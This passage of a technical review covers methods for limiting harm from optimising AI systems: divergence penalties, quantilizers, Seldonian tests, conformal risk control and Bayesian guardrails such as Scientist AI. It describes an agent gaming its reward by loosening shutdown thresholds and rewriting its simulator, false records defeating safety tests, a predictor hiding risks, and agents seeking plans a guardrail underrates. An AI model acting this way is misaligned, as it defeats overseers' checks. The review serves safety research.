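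A penalty on the *χ² divergence*, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference model's answers, does more. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) contains a lemma that, applied to the reward model's error ξ, gives

|average of ξ under π| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(average of ξ² under π₀)

If the typical error on the reference model's answers is 0.1 and χ² is 3, the average error after training is at most 0.2, so the true reward is at least the proxy reward minus 0.2. This requires only that the errors have a finite mean square, not independence or thin tails. In the example with rewards above a million, χ² is about 10⁸, so any reasonable limit would rule out the change. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that χ² penalties give guarantees that KL penalties cannot.

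Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes KL divergence and log(1 + χ²). They proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the proxy reward for some tails thicker than exponential, though not for power laws. In their experiments, they thickened the tails by raising rewards to powers of up to 10. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. However, they gave every penalty the same weight, and because these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence, the more stable models also trained under a stricter penalty.

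Another option is to correct the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers and reports that models trained with it needed no KL penalty.

### Choosing at random from the best

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general case for limited optimisation. They imagine an agent that runs the software of a power grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. The agent increases its reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and by rewriting the simulator. They prove that, under certain conditions, ruling out all such failures requires a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Their main assumption is that the value of one outcome, or group of outcomes, reveals nothing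 about the others. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which states that even with very little information, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation are better than no optimisation, though it does not specify the right amount.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed a way to limit optimisation, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

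A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the actions careful people would take. It ranks the actions by the measure and draws one at random from the top fraction q of D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm of action a that the measure misses. The quantilizer chooses an action in the top fraction with probability Q(a) = D(a)/q, or less for an action on the boundary, and never chooses the others. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and therefore

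Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base, even if an adversary chose h. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst case (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, all the harm could lie in that action, and the expected harm would then exceed the bound.

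Suppose the base imitates good librarians and recommends the anti-vaccine video H once in a million times, or 1,000 times among a platform's billion daily recommendations. If the measure is normally distributed, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average score (standard deviations above the base) | Recommendations of H per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100,000 |
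| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000,000 |

Each step multiplies the possible harm by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. A maximiser could recommend H a billion times a day.

*Best-of-n* sampling, which developers of language models already use, has the same kind of guarantee. The reference model generates n answers and the reward model picks one. An answer must be among the n to be picked, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in a single sample. The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the reference model.

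### When the bound is useless

The bound requires that h is never negative, so the measure may overrate actions but not underrate them. Otherwise, large hidden benefits in the base can offset large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may select only the harms. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three video games with flawed scores. In one, the program earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop forward. Maximisers exploited the flaw in all three games and did worse than quantilizers. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theorem applied.

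The LessWrong comment *explained simply quantilizers* warns that repetition also weakens the guarantee. With q = 0.1, ten separate decisions can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Drawing the whole sequence at once brings this limit back down to ten times. But the quantilizer is then very unlikely to find a plan that the base distribution would almost never produce, and such plans are much of what people hope to get from very capable systems.

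The proof also assumes that an action does the same harm no matter which system takes it. A recommender that gradually changes its users' tastes violates this assumption, because a video that was harmless to the librarians' audience may harm an audience already hooked on similar ones.

Finally, somebody has to choose q, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how to estimate the base's expected error or settle on an acceptable risk. Finding no harmful recommendations in a sample of 10,000 from the librarians would still allow a harmful rate of up to about 0.03%, as in the engineer's test. At q = 0.01, the bound would then be 3%, or 30 million harmful recommendations a day. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million samples with no harmful recommendations among them.

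## Limits on harm that hold with a stated probability

The user of a quantilizer has to choose q without knowing how much harm a given q will do. It would be easier to state how much harm is acceptable and let the data determine how far the system may go. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) defined a class of learning algorithms that work this way and named them *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

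### A harm measure, a tolerance and a test

The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that a solution is acceptable if its g is at most 0, and a tolerance δ. An algorithm a that learns from data D is Seldonian if

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Only the data are random in this guarantee. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of the datasets the user might have collected lead to an unacceptable system. If the user happens to collect one of those datasets, the system stays unacceptable until somebody replaces it.

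Most Seldonian algorithms have three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one *candidate* that performs well and seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is at most 0, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm returns an unacceptable candidate only if the true g is above 0 while the bound is at or below 0. The bound must then be wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof doesn't depend on how step 2 works, so the candidate can be a neural network of any size. But the test needs fresh data, because a search through many solutions tends to pick one that looks better on the first part of the data than it really is.

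The answer "No Solution Found" counts as safe, and the user then typically keeps the existing system. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the paper, notes that an algorithm that always gives this answer is Seldonian. Such an algorithm is safe but useless.

### A test with Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose a platform wants at most 1% of a new recommender's suggestions to discourage vaccination. Then g is the harmful share minus 0.01. For the test, the candidate makes one recommendation to each of n randomly chosen users, and reviewers label each recommendation as harmful (1) or not (0). Hoeffding's inequality states that for independent values between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

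true share ≤ observed share + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the last term is 1.22 percentage points, so the candidate fails even if the reviewers find no harmful recommendations. With n = 40,000, the term is 0.61 points, and the candidate passes if they find at most 155.

Hoeffding's inequality is looser than necessary here because it also covers values that vary much more than a rare event does. With a tighter bound, the engineer who audited 10,000 recommendations and found none harmful could limit the harmful rate to 0.03%. An algorithm can also need less data if it assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and uses Student's t-test. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one. On synthetic data about job applicants, their strict algorithm needed about 300,000 records to return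 a solution more than half the time, while the quasi-Seldonian one needed about 10,000.

However, the t-test is a poor choice for rare harms. It estimates uncertainty from how much the sample varies, and a sample with no harmful recommendations doesn't vary. After only 100 reviews that found no harm, the bound on the harmful share would be zero.

### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first tried the method on data from 43,303 students in Brazil. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. They defined undesirable behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 between the average prediction errors for men and women, and set δ to 0.05. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28. Three quasi-Seldonian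 variants kept the gap to 0.03 or less, but their overall errors were slightly larger.

Ordinary regression with an added penalty for unfairness could also work, but the user would have to guess the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, and a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04.

The quasi-Seldonian variants returned a solution in all 43,303 rounds of this test. But each round left out just one student, so the training sets were nearly identical and the results are weak evidence of how the algorithm would do on new data. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. They ran 250 trials with resampled data for each combination of definition and amount of data. The Seldonian algorithms stayed below the 5% failure limit throughout, while two other fairness methods each violated at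 least one definition.

The insulin experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a calculator with two personal settings recommends the dose. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers assumed that a physician had specified a range for the two settings, and the algorithm could replace it with one of 27 narrower ranges. The constraint was that the new range must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than the original range did, again with δ = 0.05.

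The algorithm had to evaluate the narrower ranges using data from days when the patient had used the original range. It used *importance sampling*, which gives a recorded day more weight if its settings are more likely under the new range than under the old one. In 200 trials on one simulated adult, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after about five months. However, it often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which it had no instruction to limit.

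### Language models with a safety test

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harmfulness on human comparisons. Each language model learned to earn a high reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. It then had to pass a t-test on prompts held back from training.

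The researchers compared this with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no such test. They ran each method once at each of five thresholds. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

In 30 runs with δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. Thirty runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, so this barely confirms the promised limit of 10%. The runs also used resamples of the same data rather than new data.

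A larger problem is that g is the average score from the cost model. Harmless answers can have negative costs, so many of them can offset a few very harmful ones. Training also optimises the language model against the cost model and may exploit the cost model's errors. The safety test cannot detect this because it uses the same cost model.

### Conformal risk control

A second method starts from a finished model and adjusts a single setting. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, call the setting λ, and a larger λ means more caution. For a video platform, λ could be the strictness of a filter that blocks suspected misinformation. The operator collects n *calibration* cases with known outcomes, computes the loss Lᵢ(λ) for each, and picks the least cautious λ for which

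( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss and α is the acceptable average loss. The theorem is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Adding B treats the next case as the worst possible. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most their average. Suppose α is 1%, there are 999 calibration cases, and the loss is 1 whenever a harmful video gets through. The operator picks the least strict filter that lets through at most nine harmful videos in the calibration set.

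This guarantee has no δ. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it holds on average over both the calibration data and the next case, so a particular calibrated system can exceed α. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the measured rate was above 10% in about 45% of the splits, though some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 would allow a true rate above 10% for at most 5% of datasets.

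The theorem also requires that more caution never increases the loss. The video filter meets this requirement, but a filter that removes doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers does not if the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false, because removing a true claim can raise that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that for some losses of this kind, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

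*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two proposed repairs for losses that can rise as the system becomes more cautious. One replaces each case's loss at the setting λ with its largest loss at any setting at least as cautious, which preserves the guarantee but can make the system far too cautious. The other does the same to the average loss, which is less restrictive, but the proof covers only the limit of infinite data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof needs monotonicity only to make the chosen setting *stable*, meaning that one more case hardly affects it. Other stable procedures can therefore have guarantees too.

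*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents. The operator has an old policy known to be safe and a new one optimised for reward. A cap β limits how many times more likely an action may be under the deployed policy than under the old one, much as 1/q does for a quantilizer. To choose β, the algorithm reweights the harms recorded under the old policy to estimate how much harm each cap would allow. It starts close to the old policy and loosens the cap as long as the estimate, plus a margin, stays within α. The deployed agent then draws actions from the new policy and rejects some to stay within the cap.

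The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data if losses are bounded and the procedure is stable. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

### Three million clean trials

These experiments had tolerances between 1% and 30%, which are far too high when the possible harm is a catastrophe. The engineer's formula, ln(1/δ)/n, shows how much testing a lower tolerance would take. With δ = 0.05, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

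| Failure rate to certify | Clean trials needed | Failures still possible per day, at a billion decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many trials, whereas certifying a failure rate a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many. The system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in a million decisions has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, certifying a rate of one in a million takes 4.7 million trials rather than three million.

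Neither general method does much better. With Hoeffding's inequality, certifying a limit of one in a million takes 1.5 trillion clean trials. Conformal risk control needs 999,999 clean cases, because the added B alone contributes 1/(n + 1) to the average. This is fewer than three million only because its guarantee is weaker.

A platform that makes a billion recommendations a day produces three million in about four minutes, but somebody has to label them. At one minute each, labeling them takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic reviewer would be faster, but the platform would then need evidence that the reviewer hardly ever misses a harmful video.

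If a platform retrains its recommender every day with δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows an average of 18 unsafe updates a year. To keep the chance of even one unsafe update in a year below 5%, the platform could set δ to 0.05/365, which with Hoeffding's inequality requires about three times as much test data each day.

Counting trials gives no useful limit on the risk of the worst outcomes. A collapse in vaccination, for example, would result from the combined effect of billions of recommendations, and there is only one society to observe. Even if ten years without a catastrophe counted as ten independent trials, they would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 26%. Nobody can run more trials on purpose, because a single failure would be a catastrophe. To limit harms that nobody has observed, a system needs a model of how they could happen.

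### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials. If the engineer's 10,000 clean recommendations went to only 100 users, and each user always got much the same videos, she has in effect 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Independence also fails if a developer who gets "No Solution Found" adjusts the candidate and tests it again on the same data. The insulin algorithm tested all 27 ranges on the same data, but it allowed for this by dividing δ among the tests.

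The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble past ones. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may rephrase them to evade detection. When the certified failure rate is very low, even a tiny change can break the guarantee. If one request in 100,000 is a new kind of attack that always succeeds, a system certified at one failure in a million fails at least ten times as often as its certificate allows. Conformal risk control can correct for a shift if the operator knows how much more likely each kind of case has become, but operators can't count on knowing this about attacks. Prinster and colleagues account for the shift that an agent causes by choosing different actions, but they assume that the world responds to each action as before. A recommender that changes its users' tastes would violate that assumption.

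Someone also has to be able to measure the harm. Low blood sugar shows up on a meter the same day, but a child who misses a vaccination because of a video may fall ill years later, and no record will link the illness to the video. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

### One false record

The last assumption is that nobody has falsified the data. Three failures in three million trials support a limit of only 2.6 failures per million, but someone who relabels those failures as clean can make the trials appear to certify a limit of one per million. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) found that tests based on importance sampling are much more fragile than this example suggests when records cover many steps.

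Each record in such a test is a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one run. Its weight is the product, over all steps, of the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If every action is three times as likely under the new policy, a ten-step trajectory has a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. An attacker's best strategy is therefore to invent a trajectory with the largest possible weight and a perfect score.

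Ozisik and Thomas tested two versions of importance sampling in a diabetes simulation and a simple game on a grid. They started with 1,500 genuine records and a new policy that was worse than the old one. In the diabetes simulation, the new policy's true score was 0.145 and the old policy's was 0.218. Practitioners often prefer the *weighted* version, which divides by the total weight of all records, because it needs less data. With this version, a single false record was enough to make the worse policy pass, because that record outweighed all the others.

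It took 49 false records, about 3% of the total, to defeat the plain version. This number follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of 3.11% of the largest possible weight when δ = 0.05 and there are 1,549 records. Each false record adds 1/1,549 of that weight to the average, so 49 of them add 3.16% and cancel the margin. But the plain version is hardly a better choice, because its margin was so wide that it would also have rejected good policies on honest data.

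Their repair, *Panacea*, caps every weight. The user states the largest number of false records to expect and how far those records may shift the bound, and the algorithm computes the cap from these two numbers. When the user allowed a shift of at most 0.01, the weighted version in the diabetes simulation withstood 64 false records and failed at the 65th. With an allowed shift of 1, a single false record was again enough to make it fail. The cap also shrinks the weights of honest records, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often.

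Panacea's guarantee holds only if the user's limit on the number of false records is correct. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing it on known error rates, such as those of software that reads doctors' handwritten notes. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker will send as many false records as the operator accepts, so the limit then has to come from other defences, such as verifying who supplied each record.

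## Acting cautiously across many possible world models

To limit the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, a system needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. For example, before a video platform adds a button that sends a video to all of a viewer's contacts at once, it has to judge whether the button would make anti-vaccine videos spread so widely that vaccination collapsed.

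A single world model may be wrong about exactly the thing that matters. The Bayesian approach therefore keeps many of them as rival hypotheses. Each hypothesis τ starts with a *prior* probability P(τ). Once data D arrive, its *posterior* probability is proportional to

P(τ) · P(D | τ)

so hypotheses that predicted the data well gain weight. A cautious system refuses an action if any hypothesis that is still plausible predicts serious harm. The difficulty is deciding how improbable a hypothesis must be before the system may ignore it.

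### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that collects rewards between 0 and 1. A *mentor*, such as a careful person, can act in its place. At every step, the agent

1. takes its most probable world models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the posterior probability,
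2. finds the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models,
3. estimates what the mentor would earn, using one world model and one model of the mentor drawn at random from its posteriors, and
4. lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero.

The main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a collapse in vaccination. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. The set of world models contains the true one and also a *trap* version, which is identical until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Until E happens, both models predict the same data, so no evidence can make the trap less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the trap stays among the models the agent consults. A plan that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent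 chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

If w is the trap's prior probability, the agent never causes E for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

For a trap with a prior of one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. The theorem covers any event that a program can recognise from the history of actions and observations, within limits on computing time and memory that depend on the set of world models.

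Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of calling the mentor tends to zero, but they gave no rate for either result. They note that general finite-time performance bounds are impossible, because any agent in an unknown environment may make a mistake it cannot recover from.

The agent does more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, and an observer who watches for long enough becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased. The observer had never been that certain before. The main theorem implies that, for β close to 1, the mentor almost certainly makes the choice that brings the observer to 99%. So the agent can create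 a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor causes an unprecedented event E. A platform that relies on the theorem needs a mentor who is safe in those situations too.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Most companies would want a check that they can add to an existing agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies such a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. The guardrail considers different theories of how the world works, one of which is assumed to be correct. Most of the theories could underestimate the harm, but the highest estimate under any of them is never below the correct one. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

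The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the set of hypotheses is countable and that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero. For each hypothesis, the guardrail multiplies the posterior by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, and it picks the hypothesis with the largest product. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the largest posterior, so a different one can be picked only if harm is at least as likely under it. The probability of harm under the picked hypothesis is then an upper bound on the real risk. But the theorem doesn't include a figure for how much data is enough, so a user can't tell whether the bound already holds.

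When a system acts, its data are rarely independent. A recommender's choices, for example, change what its viewers do next. For dependent data, the guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest risk h among them. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ this value is an upper bound on the real risk at every step.

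The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true model's posterior probability is positive and does not rise on average. The chance that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Since that product is more than α, the true model stays on the list.

### Three hypotheses and three changes

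Suppose the platform considers three changes and allows a change only if its risk of causing a collapse in vaccination is at most 1%. It has three hypotheses about its viewers: their opinions are fixed, videos slowly persuade them, or rumours spread by themselves past a tipping point. The table gives each hypothesis's posterior probability and the risk it predicts.

| Change | Fixed opinions (90%) | Slow persuasion (9%) | Tipping point (1%) |
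|---|---|---|---|
| Longer autoplay | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Automatic health playlists | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| Sharing button | 0.1% | 0.2% | 40% |

The guardrail allows longer autoplay at any α. Its decisions on the other two depend on the setting:

| α | Hypotheses consulted | Health playlists | Sharing button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fixed opinions | Allowed, 10% chance that the risk is over the limit | Allowed, 1% chance that the risk is over the limit |
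| 0.05 | Fixed opinions, slow persuasion | Refused, 90% chance that this is needless | Allowed, 1% chance that the risk is over the limit |
| 0.005 | All three | Refused, 90% chance that this is needless | Refused, 99% chance that this is needless |

Refusing the sharing button is almost certainly unnecessary, but it avoids a 40% risk of catastrophe if there is a tipping point, which has a 1% chance of being the case. A guardrail that averaged the risk over the hypotheses would allow both changes, because the averages are 0.59% and 0.51%.

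If the three hypotheses started with equal priors, the theorem gives a guarantee of about 98.5% for α = 0.005, 85% for α = 0.05, and no guarantee for α = 0.5.

### Ten levers that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers on a machine. Each lever has ten known features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. There are 1,024 hypotheses about what is on the list, all equally probable at the start. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

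With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions this game violates, was about as cautious as the other guardrail with a low α.

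A 95% guarantee in this game requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024. The estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer levers. For levers that exploded half the time, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

A guardrail with access to the hidden list also allowed many explosions when its risk limit was 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%. The limit per action therefore has to be far below the risk people would accept over the system's lifetime.

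### When caution forbids everything

The traps that Cohen and Hutter's theorem relies on also make needless refusals hard to eliminate. For any untried action, such as changing the platform's logo, some hypothesis fits all the data so far and predicts disaster.

Ordinary priors give such hypotheses little weight, but the guarantee may require a guardrail to consult them anyway. A common choice is to halve a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Once the true hypothesis has most of the posterior probability, a guardrail this cautious would also consult nearly every trap whose trigger takes up to about 1,000 extra bits to describe. Those bits can encode up to about 125 characters of text, which is enough to describe most new actions anyone would propose.

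Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which only the mentor acts and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This can greatly raise the truth's probability, and the probabilities of its traps rise in the same proportion, so a lower β gives the same guarantee. But a trap's probability never rises relative to the truth's during this period. If a trap started out a million times less probable than the truth, a 99% guarantee still requires a β of at least 99.999999%.

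Their agent avoids paralysis because the mentor can try new things. If the mentor changes the logo and the rewards continue, this shows that changing it is not a trap, and the agent can change logos from then on. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a mentor as a remedy for overcaution. This works for logos, but if a sharing button might cause a catastrophe, somebody still has to press it first, and the agent's caution only passes that decision to the mentor.

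### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build a guardrail of this kind for AI systems in general. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term plan to train a world model and an inference machine from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior.

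Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first be used to block harmful actions by other companies' AI systems.

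The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) centres on a *Predictor*, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, software rewrites most of the data as records of who said what. "Vaccines are dangerous" becomes "this website stated on this date that vaccines are dangerous", and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim itself is true. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes intermediate statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor can average over them.

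The safety theorem in this paper concerns a different danger from the 2024 bound, namely that training might by accident produce a Predictor that hides risks in order to bring something about. The researchers group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. The probability of getting a dangerous one is then at most

C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If one in a billion Predictors were dangerous and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R is small because hiding a complex plan takes many coordinated false answers. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They have not measured either number.

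The paper contains no experiments, and it gives requirements for the data-rewriting software but no finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over hypotheses rather than taking the highest estimate from any plausible one. In the platform example, an averaging guardrail would need a limit below 0.51% to stop the sharing button.

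*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use an untrusted agent if its guardrail has to be just as intelligent.

### If the truth is not on the list

All these results assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. If longer autoplay is actually the dangerous change, no setting of α will make the guardrail block it, because all three hypotheses put its risk below 1%.

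One response is to use an enormous set of world models. Cohen and Hutter include every world model that a computer program can approximate. Bengio and colleagues include causal models written as programs of any length, because every known scientific theory can be expressed this way. This makes it plausible that the set contains the true model, but no computer can search such a set. A larger set also gives each hypothesis a smaller prior, so the system must act more cautiously for the guarantee to hold.

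When the data are independent and no hypothesis in the set is true, the posterior settles on the hypotheses that predict the data best on average, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024. Such a hypothesis can predict viewing times almost perfectly and still be wrong about a collapse in vaccination, because the data contain no such collapse. A useful theorem might not need a true hypothesis, but it would need one that is close to the truth about harm, and no amount of ordinary data can establish that.

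*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, does not require any hypothesis to describe the whole world correctly. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, so it can specify some things and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that the sharing button raises vaccine refusal by at most two percentage points, with no assumption about what else viewers do. The true distribution only has to be in one of the sets. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

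This makes learning possible in a world too complex to model fully, but it doesn't remove the problem of unseen harm. If a hypothesis doesn't specify what the button does, the worst case is a catastrophe, so the agent refuses. To allow the button, the agent needs a hypothesis that limits the harm, and that limit has to be correct. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list a similar open problem, deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

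### Whether anyone can compute the posterior

A computer can update 1,024 hypotheses exactly. For larger sets, researchers train a neural network to estimate the posterior directly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) shows that this can work on a small task, recommending flights. A language model trained on the outputs of an exact Bayesian model behaved almost like that model, while training on the correct answers alone worked less well. This method requires an exact Bayesian model to train on, which nobody has for the world as a whole.

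*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models already give mutually consistent probabilities, as Scientist AI should. For example, a model might have to judge a claim from a source whose reliability it can only infer from past reports. It might give a 60% probability that the source is careful, and a probability that the claim is true of 90% if the source is careful and 30% if not. When asked directly, it should then give the claim a probability of 66%.

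The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculations by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Smaller models were less consistent, especially on claims with several linked parts. More reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors, so a guardrail could use inconsistency as a warning sign.

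Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error against the truth was 0.34 in log-odds, about four times its average inconsistency. Potash also restricted the test to probabilities between 10% and 90%. A guardrail against catastrophe has to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, and both are far outside that range.

The accuracy result for Scientist AI is that confident mistakes become rare among the questions the system normally receives. These rare mistakes matter more when an agent searches for them, and an agent rewarded for getting its plans approved may learn to propose plans whose risk the Predictor underestimates. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024.

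### What counts as harm

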